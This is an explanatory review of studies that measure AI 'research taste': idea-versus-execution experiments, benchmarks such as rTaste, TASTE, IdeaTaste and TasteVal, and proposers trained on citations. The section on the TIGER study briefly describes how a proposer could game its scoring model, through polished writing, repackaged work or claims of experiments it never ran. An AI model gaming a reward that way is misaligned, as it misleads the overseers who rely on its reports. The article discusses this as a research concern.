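Funders rarely learn what a rejected proposal would have produced. This is easier to find out in AI research, because many experiments need only a computer and a few weeks of work, and by 2026 AI agents could finish small ones in minutes. Several studies have therefore compared how good ideas looked as proposals with how they turned out.

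### Ideas on paper

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Forty-nine of them each wrote one research idea within ten days, for $300 and the chance of a $1,000 bonus. Seventy-nine, including 24 of the writers, wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. Each writer had to pick one of seven topics, such as reducing social bias, and propose a new way of prompting a model. Within those limits, they chose what to try.

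The competing ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote 4,000 on each topic, only about 200 of them distinct. The model ranked the distinct ideas by comparing them in pairs, and its top choices went to the reviewers. To hide each idea's source, the researchers had a model rewrite them all in the same style.

On a scale of 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84. The difference was statistically significant in all three of the study's tests. The AI's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility and slightly higher overall, but chance could explain both differences.

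The comparison was not quite even, because the model had picked each of its entries over many others, while 37 of the 49 human writers had thought of their idea on the spot. On average, they placed it in the top 43 percent of ideas they had worked on. Even so, the model seems to have been worse at choosing among its ideas than at producing them. When the study's lead author chose from the same pool, only 17 of the 49 choices matched the model's, and the average overall mark rose from 4.85 to 5.34. That difference is on the edge of what chance could produce.

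The reviewers also agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. Si and colleagues split them into two groups and tested whether both ranked the same ideas near the top or bottom. The groups agreed 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On the same test, reviewers for the 2021 NeurIPS conference, who could see papers' results, agreed 66 percent of the time. Reviewers' overall scores for the ideas had a correlation of 0.85 with their scores for excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility, so an idea could score well even if nobody could make it work.

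### Forty-three ideas carried out

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested the ideas by recruiting 43 more researchers and giving each one idea to carry out. Nineteen received a person's idea and 24 received an AI's, without being told which. They could change details such as the data, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers, which 58 reviewers then scored without knowing who had supplied the ideas. The study had the same advantage as a grant lottery, because the researchers received their ideas at random from topics they knew and could not avoid the ones that looked weak.

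The table gives average marks out of 10. Reviewers marked "effectiveness" before the project by how well they expected the method to work, and afterwards by how well it had worked.

| | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | AI's ideas, before | AI's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
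| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After the ideas were carried out, the AI's scores fell more than the researchers' on every measure, by margins that chance would rarely produce. The AI's final scores were also lower on every measure, but with only 43 projects, this gap could easily be chance. The AI's initial advantage had disappeared, but the study does not establish that the researchers' ideas were better.

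Part of the fall may be due to chance. The AI ideas in this study started with higher marks for effectiveness than the AI's ideas in general (6.00, compared with about 5.5), while the human ideas started a little lower than usual (4.83, compared with 5.10). Marks that are high partly by chance tend to fall when measured again. This could account for up to 0.8 points of the 1.8-point difference between the falls in effectiveness for AI and human ideas, leaving at least one point unexplained.

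The reviewers' comments suggest why. People reading a plan often assumed the method would work, and one wrote that the idea would be exciting if the experiments showed a clear improvement. People reading the finished paper could see that the method hadn't beaten a simpler one, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that reviewers of the plan had almost entirely overlooked. The AI was also less realistic about what a small project could do. Six of its ideas required people to rate a model's answers, and the researchers used automatic ratings instead to save time and money. But leaving out these six ideas did not change the result.

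The early marks also poorly predicted which ideas within each group would do well. The correlation between overall marks before and after the ideas were carried out was 0.16 for the researchers' ideas and −0.09 for the AI's. For excitement about the AI's ideas, the correlation was −0.32, although with 24 ideas the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.09. On this evidence, an overseer who approved the proposals with the highest marks would have done little better than one who chose at random.

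Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, but newer models have a similar weakness. *IdeaTaste*, which compared model proposals with human papers in November 2026, also found that the proposals fell short mainly in execution. They trailed the papers by 8 points on execution when people had pursued the same idea, and by 15 points when they had not.

### 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last

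In *rTaste* (October 2026), the agents chose their own questions, whereas the researchers in Si's studies set the topics. Six models each read seven language-processing papers from August and September and used each paper as inspiration for five small experiments. Each model did this once alone and once as a team of several copies that drafted and criticised experiments. One model's provider refused a request, which left 415 experiments instead of 420.

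Every experiment had to run on one machine within 45 minutes. For each of its five experiments, the agent stated in advance which number it would measure, what threshold the number had to pass, and the probability of passing. It then ranked the five by how worthwhile it thought they were. Another model, which had not seen the ranking, attempted every experiment, and 412 produced a result. Proposing and running five experiments cost about $15 for a single researcher and $24 for a team. The whole study cost roughly $1,600 before any judging. Because the study could afford to run every experiment, it could compare those each agent favoured with those it would have passed over.

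Three models then audited the results. An experiment counted as sound if it followed its plan and produced valid evidence, and as valuable if it scored at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. Two models searched the literature, and an experiment counted as new if neither found close earlier work. Of the 415 experiments, 194 were sound, valuable and new.

Many of these were obvious next steps. Only 73 of the 194 also went beyond the original paper with a less obvious idea, one that at least two of three reviewing models predicted few or none of ten researchers would list. Across all the experiments, 66 percent built on the paper, 24 percent checked one of its claims and 5 percent opened a new direction. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same check, whether they worked alone or as a team.

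GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two-thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper and were not obvious, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 proposed experiments closer to it. Yet the reviewing models recommended a larger follow-up study more often for the two Claude models' experiments. An institute's choice of one of these models to set its research agenda would partly determine how adventurous the agenda is.

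### What a good forecast shows

Someone with good research taste should have some idea of how an experiment will turn out. *rTaste* measured this with the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability that the result will pass the threshold, and o is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an agent gives an experiment a 70 percent chance. If the result passes, the agent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if it fails, the agent scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Anyone can score 0.25 by always saying 50 percent.

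The agents' forecasts scored 0.192, where lower is better. A simple forecast that gave every experiment the pass rate seen on the other six papers scored 0.240, so the agents knew something about their own experiments. But part of their advantage could have come from knowing how strict their thresholds were, since some models set much stricter ones than others. A forecast based only on how often each model's experiments passed would have scored about 0.22, which would account for nearly half of the advantage. GPT-6 Luna, one of the two smaller models, scored 0.251, slightly worse than forecasting 50 percent every time.

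A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the original paper and the five plans, forecast about as well as the agent that had searched the literature and designed the experiments. Averaging the six models' forecasts gave a score of 0.179, better than the agents' own. This is encouraging for an overseer, who could get independent forecasts from a written plan without trusting the agent that wrote it. However, the plans in this study were unusually complete because another model had to be able to carry them out.

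Predictive accuracy alone is a poor test of research taste, because an agent can improve its score by proposing experiments with predictable results. If every experiment has a 95 percent chance of passing and the agent predicts that chance, its expected score is about 0.05, where lower is better. If every experiment has even odds, the agent can't expect to do better than 0.25, however good its judgment. An overseer who rewarded low scores would therefore discourage the most informative experiments.

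Whether a result passes also depends on where the agent set the threshold. Four of the agents tested nearly the same idea about one paper, and the reviewers read all four results as supporting the idea. Three agents set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth set it at 8 and failed.

Asking a forecaster to compare two ideas avoids this problem, because the forecaster does not set the test. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods from conference papers and asked which had performed better on a set of standard tests. On 45 pairs from language processing, the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9 percent of the time, no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs was right 64.4 percent of the time. The difference between 29 correct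 pairs and 22 is weak evidence that the model predicts better than people, but the model also got 77 percent right on the full set of 1,585 pairs. Models without this training did about as well as guessing.

Later work suggests that good forecasts depend mainly on experience of past results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained on past comparisons matched or beat much larger ones without that training. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) gave models lessons from more than 2,600 records of past experiments. When the models then chose which experiments to run on a fixed budget, the best improvement they found was 15.8 percent larger. Adding this experience could help more than switching to another model. If experience matters this much, an overseer without access to a laboratory's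 past results may forecast worse than the system it oversees, even if the two are equally able.

Comparing ideas with each other and forecasting improvement both have a clear winner on a fixed measure. These tasks test whether a forecaster knows what will work, but not whether the problem was worth solving.

### Did the agents pick their best experiments?

The rankings in *rTaste* come closer to testing choice. The auditors ranked each set of five experiments after seeing the results, and the agent's first choice was also their favourite in 38 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent expected from a random pick. The agent's first choice matched their favourite only 3 percentage points more often than the experiment it had written down first, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −8 to 15, so the study found no measurable benefit from the agent's ranking.

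In 47 percent of cases, the agent ranked the first experiment it had written at the top, and the first one written was usually an obvious follow-up. The agents also favoured experiments that were likely to pass. Of their first choices, 47 percent met the threshold, compared with 29 percent of their last choices. But their first choices were no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

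The agents knew that all five experiments would run regardless of how they ranked them. They might rank more carefully if the ranking determined funding, and *rTaste* proposes a next study in which agents are given a budget to divide.

The most serious limitation is that models supplied every label. The auditors, like the agents, tended to favour obvious follow-ups and experiments that had passed, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared preference. Two of the three auditors were also among the six models tested. No person judged whether the 194 experiments were worth doing, and no one ran the larger studies these experiments were supposed to justify.

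In the one direct check on the auditors, another model inserted a known defect into copies of ten experiments. The majority of the auditors caught eight of the defects and flagged none of the originals. That is reassuring about gross errors in carrying out an experiment, but a defect in the code is much easier to define than a poor choice of question. Pairs of auditors agreed more on research value (0.56 to 0.69) than on whether an experiment had followed its plan (0.09 to 0.32), on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two models that judged novelty scored 0.27 on the same scale, and one called 387 experiments distinct from earlier work while the other called 298 distinct. The total of 194 would therefore change with a different choice of judges.

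### Models that approve weak plans

To save money, a laboratory might ask a model to filter proposals before running the experiments. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by turning 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, back into proposals without results. They kept only papers whose reviewers broadly agreed about soundness, meaning whether the experiments could properly test the hypothesis. Twelve models then judged each proposal.

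With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 92 percent of the sound proposals and 74 percent of the weak ones. With a strict prompt, which told them to reject anything not clearly strong, they approved 36 percent of the sound proposals and 20 percent of the weak ones. On average, the strict prompt made the models approve fewer proposals without making them better at telling the two kinds apart. Claude Opus 4.6 did get better at this under the strict prompt, but GPT-5.4 rejected every sound proposal.

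The conference reviewers had seen complete papers, so their scores might have depended on results the models could not see. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 65 percent of the proposals these experts considered unsound. But only one expert judged each proposal, so the study does not show how often people would make the same mistake.

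The models did detect some design flaws. When the researchers inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 percent to 1 percent, but it missed subtler faults. Grant panels show roughly the opposite pattern, agreeing most about poor applications and struggling to rank good ones. A model with an ordinary prompt would be a weak replacement for human reviewers at identifying poor proposals, which is what they do best. Even a perfect filter for design flaws would pass a well-designed study of a question that nobody needs answered.

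### Six days on someone else's question

Research involves many more choices after someone approves the plan. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One asked how far the personas of language models can be controlled. The other asked how to detect when a model that works with tables meets data unlike the data it started from. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers, and had spent months on the same questions, graded its work.

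They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering without help, running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken machines. Their first hypotheses were also good and resembled the authors' own early approaches. But the agents did badly at deciding which hypotheses to keep. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and discarded all of them within 14 hours, based on small tests, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

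The agents failed to change course, and neither a good opening idea nor a sound plan would have prevented that. An overseer who had approved the agents' first hypotheses would have agreed with the human experts and still ended up with two poor papers. A rerun of the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same faults, although that agent used its whole budget in just over two days and found better data.

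Two papers are a small sample, and newer models have since replaced both models in the study. The graders knew that an AI had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which Kirgis and colleagues disclose as a possible bias. A larger study, *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), had a similar result on one point. It gave agents the background to 152 leading ICLR papers, and they often failed to arrive at the human researchers' key decisions. A different decision can be as good as the original, though, so this measures resemblance to the human decisions more than quality.

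The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds, that copy never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the faults that the human authors later found, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again. This might mean that models are better at recognising poor research than at avoiding it, in which case an AI reviewer could be a useful check on an AI researcher. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything, as GPT-5.4 did under the strict prompt, would have seemed just as good at recognising poor research.

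## Scoring AI against human preferences, citations and later papers

An overseer can seldom carry out every proposal and compare the results. Most tests of research taste therefore compare an AI's choices with human output, such as expert opinions, citations or the papers a field later publishes. If the health institute scored its AI by experts' preferences, the AI would do best by proposing work that specialists already find convincing. Scoring by citations would favor proposals in crowded fields, where more people can cite the result, and scoring against later papers would favor work that other laboratories were about to do anyway.

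### Agreement with experts

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a test from Anthropic of whether models can tell which of two research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The proposals are about AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the team discarded some questions and added others, ending with 45.

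The model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and a series of filters, mostly automatic, kept three. One filter favoured proposals that resembled the human ones, because the team had found that resemblance was a good sign of quality. Unusual proposals were therefore less likely to reach the reviewers.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the 135 remaining proposals. A score of 1 meant typical language-model output, and 5 meant the level of a full-time researcher. For each question, four people scored the proposals independently and stated how confident they were. They then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. Since the pairs talked separately, the team could check one pair's preferences against the other's.

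Before the discussions, people in different pairs preferred the same proposal 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49 percent afterwards. Among judgments that researchers made with strong confidence before the discussion, agreement was 59 percent. With both discussion and strong confidence, it was 68 percent, though only 58 preferences met both conditions.

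The transcripts suggest that talking can resolve some of the disagreements, such as the 17 percent in which one researcher had misread the proposal. But they also suggest that it can't resolve the 23 percent that came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave, or the 21 percent that came from different views on how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count.

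For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and they used each proposal in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77 percent of the time. For many pairs, none of these other researchers had scored both proposals, so the estimate combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs that allowed a direct check, agreement was 83 percent.

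The filtering made the labels more reliable by removing the close calls, the cases where an overseer would most want help. It also left the test dependent on a few people's views. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model's score partly measures how closely its judgments match that person's.

### What 92 pairs can show

The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60 percent of the pairs. The usual 95 percent margin of error is

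1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) ≈ 0.10,

so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent. Cutting the margin to five points would take about 370 pairs. Even the ten-point figure is somewhat optimistic, because it treats the pairs as independent when many of them share a proposal.

Picking the best of 19 scores adds to the uncertainty. If all 19 models had guessed independently, we would expect the highest score to be about 60 percent. The actual scores averaged 52 percent and were spread about as widely as guesses would be. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 56 percent, ahead of the much more capable Claude Opus 5 at 51 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 48. There is better evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48 to 60 percent when it reasoned for longer, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

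The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is also uncertain. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each. Without those pairs, the researchers' agreement falls to 70 percent and Fable 5's rises to 62 percent. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size in the remaining 52 pairs.

Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only 31 percent of the pairs whose proposals answered the same one. The researchers and the models were both told to ignore how closely a proposal answered its question, but the models often based their choice on it. When the team hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on these pairs, though there were only 18 of them. If models do this generally, they will be worse at choosing problems, because a good adviser sometimes has to recommend a better question than the one asked.

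The models also weighed the proposals' qualities differently than the researchers did. The team asked five of the models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models strongly preferred the proposals they considered more important, but these importance ratings correlated with the researchers' choices at only 0.07 to 0.23. Their novelty ratings correlated with the researchers' choices at 0.36 to 0.51 but hardly affected the models' own choices.

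In December 2025, Baig and colleagues had tried a more realistic test. An earlier system wrote 40 proposals, and the team entered the best two in the fellowship's own selection round. The selectors did not know that an AI had written them, and nobody noticed. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Two proposals are a very small sample, and because people chose them, the result is little evidence of whether an AI could have picked them.

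### Training a proposer on citations

Expert opinions are expensive, while citation counts already exist for millions of papers. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact. They measure the impact of a paper p by its expected citations in every future year:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …,

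where cₜ(p) is the number of new citations in year t. They defend this choice by appealing to the philosopher David Hume, who thought that a standard of taste could emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Citations do combine many more opinions than a panel of ten researchers.

Tong and colleagues made 720,341 pairs from papers published up to 2024, matching each paper with one from the same field and a similar date. One paper in each pair had at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30 percent of the higher count. They trained language models to read both papers' titles and abstracts and pick the more cited paper, rewarding each correct answer.

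They tested the resulting judges on 1,000 new pairs with wider gaps. A judge scored only if it picked the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. Training raised the accuracy of their largest Qwen3 model from 69.7 to 82.7 percent, slightly above GPT-5.4 at 81.6. The trained model was right on 83.1 percent of pairs from 2025, after its training data ended, and on 88.5 percent when asked to pick the paper with better conference reviews. Training also improved its accuracy when both papers came from the same academic, so it had not simply learned to recognise famous people's work.

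These are good results for predicting citations, but citations depend on the size of the field as well as the value of the work. A new method cited by 40 percent of the 50 specialists in a rare disease would get 20 citations, while a minor paper cited by 2 percent of 5,000 flu researchers would get 100. Comparing papers within a field reduces this problem, but Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their fields are broad. Their judge also predicted which paper in a pair would get more attention in the news and on social media with 86.3 percent accuracy, so it may have partly learned what gets noticed.

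An abstract also usually reports what the researchers found, which nobody knows when choosing a project. The December 2025 test that divided taste into strategic and tactical kinds was closer to choosing a project, and the models did much worse on it. It used 38 papers on training language models, ranked by how quickly they gained citations over 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 saw only a summary of each paper's core idea, and all three were about equally poor at predicting the ranking. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the full introductions and methods, which often hint at the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the actual ranking. The task was also harder because every paper was on a similar topic and had at least 20 citations. Recognising a successful paper from its abstract therefore seems much easier than picking the best of several similar ideas.

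Tong and colleagues next used a judge to train a second model to propose follow-ups to highly cited papers. For each paper, the proposer wrote several ideas and the judge compared every pair. An idea's reward was the share of its comparisons it won, so one that beat five of seven rivals earned 5/7. Training made the proposer more likely to write ideas like the winners.

Three other language models then voted on which ideas had more potential impact. The larger trained proposer beat its untrained version on 81.5 percent of 200 papers, and on 83.0 percent of 200 papers published later. Training raised its average win rate against the three voting models' own ideas from 30.3 to 54.2 percent. But nobody carried out any of the ideas, and earlier experiments had shown that reviewers can rate an AI's proposals much lower after someone carries them out.

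One of the team's comparisons suggests that much of the gain had little to do with citations. They repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citation data, and the resulting proposer still beat the untrained version on 73.0 percent of the first set of papers and 70.5 percent of the later ones. A score of 50 percent would mean no improvement. About 60 to 75 percent of the gain therefore appeared without any citation training, and some of that may simply be skill at writing what language models like.

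Language models and people can rate research ideas very differently. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, collected ratings of 2,000 research ideas from three language models and two doctoral researchers, and trained a separate predictor on each rater's scores. The predictor trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings ranked pairs of ideas in the same order as Gemini 3.7 Flash 91 percent of the time, but in the same order as one of the researchers only 46 percent of the time. The predictor trained on each researcher's ratings matched the other researcher about 75 percent of the time. Tong and colleagues used different models as voters, but three votes from language models may amount to little more than one independent opinion.

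Gu and colleagues also trained proposers to score well with their predictors, and they warn that this can raise the predicted score without improving the ideas. A proposer might earn a high score through polished writing, by repackaging old work, or by claiming experiments it never ran. Eurisko's credit-claiming heuristic similarly raised its score without discovering anything. As a safeguard, Gu and colleagues had one model rewrite every idea in neutral language before scoring, and another deduct points for faults such as invented claims and impractical plans. These measures make the known tricks less effective, but a proposer could still learn to exploit the safeguards' mistakes.

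Each of the two doctoral researchers then compared ideas from the proposer trained on their own tastes with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older model. One preferred the tailored ideas in 19 of 30 cases and the other in 17 of 30. The combined 36 of 60 could easily be chance, so there is little evidence that optimising the predicted preference produced ideas the researchers liked better.

Tong and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They note that some influential papers gain few citations at first, that their controls cannot remove every bias, and that model judges may misjudge untested ideas. They suggest carrying out some of the proposals, and say that such systems should assist human judgment rather than replace it.

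### What a field publishes next

A published paper shows that somebody chose a problem and cared enough about it to spend months on it. *IdeaTaste* used such papers to compare models' choices with those of whole research communities. Six models searched the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers compared these proposals with 11,566 papers from the first eight months of 2026.

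The first comparison was between the works that proposals and papers cited. Overlap is the number of works cited by both documents divided by the number of distinct works cited by either. If a proposal and a paper each cite 20 works and share eight, the overlap is 8/32, or 0.25. The second comparison was between their ideas. One model summarised each document's contribution type, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and another judged which of these matched.

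Even papers in the same field seldom match closely, so the researchers also compared the 2026 papers with one another and called the result the human level. On ideas, the human level was only 10.5 to 13.9 percent, depending on the area. The models averaged 26 percent of the human level on citations and 18 percent on ideas. When two models wrote as many proposals as the field had papers, their scores improved only slightly and levelled off well below the human level.

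The score for ideas gives more weight to rarer matches. If a share p of the 2026 papers match another paper on some element, a match on that element has the weight

w = −log₂ p.

In machine learning systems, 28.3 percent of papers shared a problem with another paper, so matching a problem had a weight of 1.8. Only 4.0 percent shared an approach, so matching an approach had a weight of 4.6, about two and a half times as much. The overall score therefore depends more on how researchers pursued their problems than on which problems they chose.

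The models were much better at identifying the broad tasks a field works on than the specific problems its papers address. In research on automating science, one group of DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents covered broad tasks that made up about 94 percent of the task labels on the 2026 papers. In the main comparison, agents using the same method matched the specific problem of only 3.1 percent of those papers, while 19.1 percent of the papers shared a problem with another paper.

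A proposal that matches no paper could still be a good idea that the field has overlooked. To test this, 11 reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without being told which were which. Half of the proposals matched a paper. On a scale of expected success from 0 to 100, reviewers rated unmatched proposals 26 points below unmatched papers, and matched proposals 15 points below their papers. *IdeaTaste* concludes that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities.

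The review supports this conclusion only weakly. The matched and unmatched proposals had almost the same overall rating, at 39.2 and 37.9. Reviewers also identified 86 percent of the proposals as AI-generated, so they may have judged them more harshly. They could often read in the papers' abstracts that the method had worked, which would make the papers look more likely to succeed. That would not explain why the gap was larger for unmatched proposals, but reviewers may be more doubtful about unfamiliar ideas, as reviewers were in the grant competition that tested novelty. An average over 48 unmatched proposals could also easily hide one excellent idea.

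Matching human ideas was also a poor predictor of which models wrote the best proposals. Llama 4 Scout matched the most but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and received 46.9, close to the 49.5 that reviewers gave the human papers.

The researchers reply that they use "taste" descriptively. A match means that a model predicted what people chose, and a better match need not mean better research. They also acknowledge that AI helped write some of the 2026 papers, but argue that a person still decided to release each one. This is a reasonable defence of the measurement, but it doesn't support their stronger claim that low matching reflects a deficit in taste. That claim depends on the review. Their defence will also weaken if more researchers let AI choose their topics, because a model could then match the later papers by predicting what other models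 chose.

### When the chooser is better than its judges

All three yardsticks count a departure from people's choices as an error, even when the AI has chosen better. How much this matters depends on whether people make the same mistakes as one another. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better. An expert picks it with probability q and an AI picks it with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

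agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q).

If two equally good experts agree 77 percent of the time, each must be right about 87 percent of the time. A perfect chooser would then agree with either expert about 87 percent of the time, ten points more often than the experts agree with each other, so better judgment could earn a higher score. But an AI that learned to copy one expert's mistakes would agree with that expert every time and outscore the perfect chooser.

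Experts in the same field often share mistakes, because they read the same papers and trained in similar laboratories. Suppose a shared false belief leads them all to the wrong answer on 30 of 100 pairs, and they answer the other 70 correctly. An AI that gets all 100 right scores 70 percent against their answers. Another AI that makes the same 30 mistakes as the experts, and gets 30 of the other pairs wrong, also scores 70 percent, although it is right on only 40 pairs. An overseer who saw only the scores could not tell the two AIs apart, and training on the experts' labels would teach the better one the false belief.

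Baig and colleagues argue that there is no alternative to human judgment for the research tasks that are hardest to verify, so they looked for cases where researchers agree. This is a sensible way to test current models. When a model agrees with experts on only 60 percent of fairly clear cases, its disagreements are more likely to be ordinary errors than superior insights. The test will be less useful once models do as well as the experts, because either side could then be wrong when they disagree.

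Fable 5's choices differed from the labels on about 37 of the 92 pairs, and an overseer would have to look at these disagreements. Carrying out both proposals in each of these pairs could show whose choices were better, but it would require up to 50 projects, each taking one or two people about four months. At the fellowship's limit of $15,000 a month, computing could cost up to $3 million, before salaries. Somebody would then have to decide which finished projects had been worth doing, and if the same experts did so, their shared beliefs could mislead them again.

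## TasteVal and SnyderBench: designing a study and choosing its question

Two tests from late 2026 come closest to showing whether an AI can be good at designing research but poor at choosing what to research. TasteVal measures how well a model designs experiments to solve a given problem. In SnyderBench, a model proposes both a research question and a study to answer it, and graders mark the two separately.

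### Designing experiments for a fixed problem

For TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight problems drawn from AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. They keep these secret so that future models can't train on them, but they published one they had decided not to use. In that problem, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of raw web text in nine languages and must select 500 million of them to train a small language model that can predict text in all nine. An even split would give each language about 55 million tokens, but the pool has only 12 million in Zulu, so the Zulu text would have to repeat four or five times. The researcher has to decide whether that is worth testing and what else to try first.

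The model being tested acts as the researcher. It describes each experiment in words, and a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Every researcher directs the same coder, so differences in the scores should come from how the researchers choose and interpret experiments. A monitor rejects any description so vague that the coder would have to make research decisions. The researcher gets 40 hours of computing on a single chip and sees a score for each attempt. A script then calculates the final score on data the researcher has never seen.

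Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts were paid to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours, then worked with the same coder and under the same limits. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for the models.

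The main measure is

compute multiplier = hours the expert needs to reach a score / hours the model needs to reach the same score.

Suppose the expert reaches a score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model takes all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert had after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the multipliers from different problems with a geometric mean, so a model with a multiplier of 10 on one problem and 0.4 on another would average 2. Because experiments run one at a time, a multiplier of 2 means the model reaches the same score in half the time on the same chip, not that half the hardware would be enough.

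The table also shows final scores after the full 40 hours, on a scale where a deliberately naive attempt gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
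| Best human expert | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 used its computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt. The next three models also had multipliers above 1, but their intervals include 1, so they may be no better than the expert. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight problems and a model's results can differ enormously between them. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore trust the trend more than any single model's figure. Among the leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that (95 percent interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear change of pace.

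The two recent trends can be reconciled because extra hours of experiments bring smaller and smaller gains. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, but its final score was only 1.14 times as high. If efficiency and final score are always related in this way, doubling the efficiency multiplier raises the final score by a little over a tenth. A multiplier that doubles every 3 months would then double the final score about every 19 months, which is within the 95 percent interval for the measured trend (8.4 to 29.8 months). So the rapid growth since December 2025 largely reflects models reaching a given result sooner, which matters more to a laboratory short of computing time than to one that needs a much better answer.

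The comparison set a typical model run against the best human attempt, which made it harder for the models. On the other hand, the experts had to learn to work through an unfamiliar coder. The monitor rejected about one in nine of their experiments, mostly for leaving out details, though rejections used none of their computing time. The models were far cheaper. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

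The experts were still better at telling a real improvement from chance. The strongest experts first measured how much the score changed when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could more easily mistake luck for progress. An overseer reading its reports would need to ask it to repeat its experiments.

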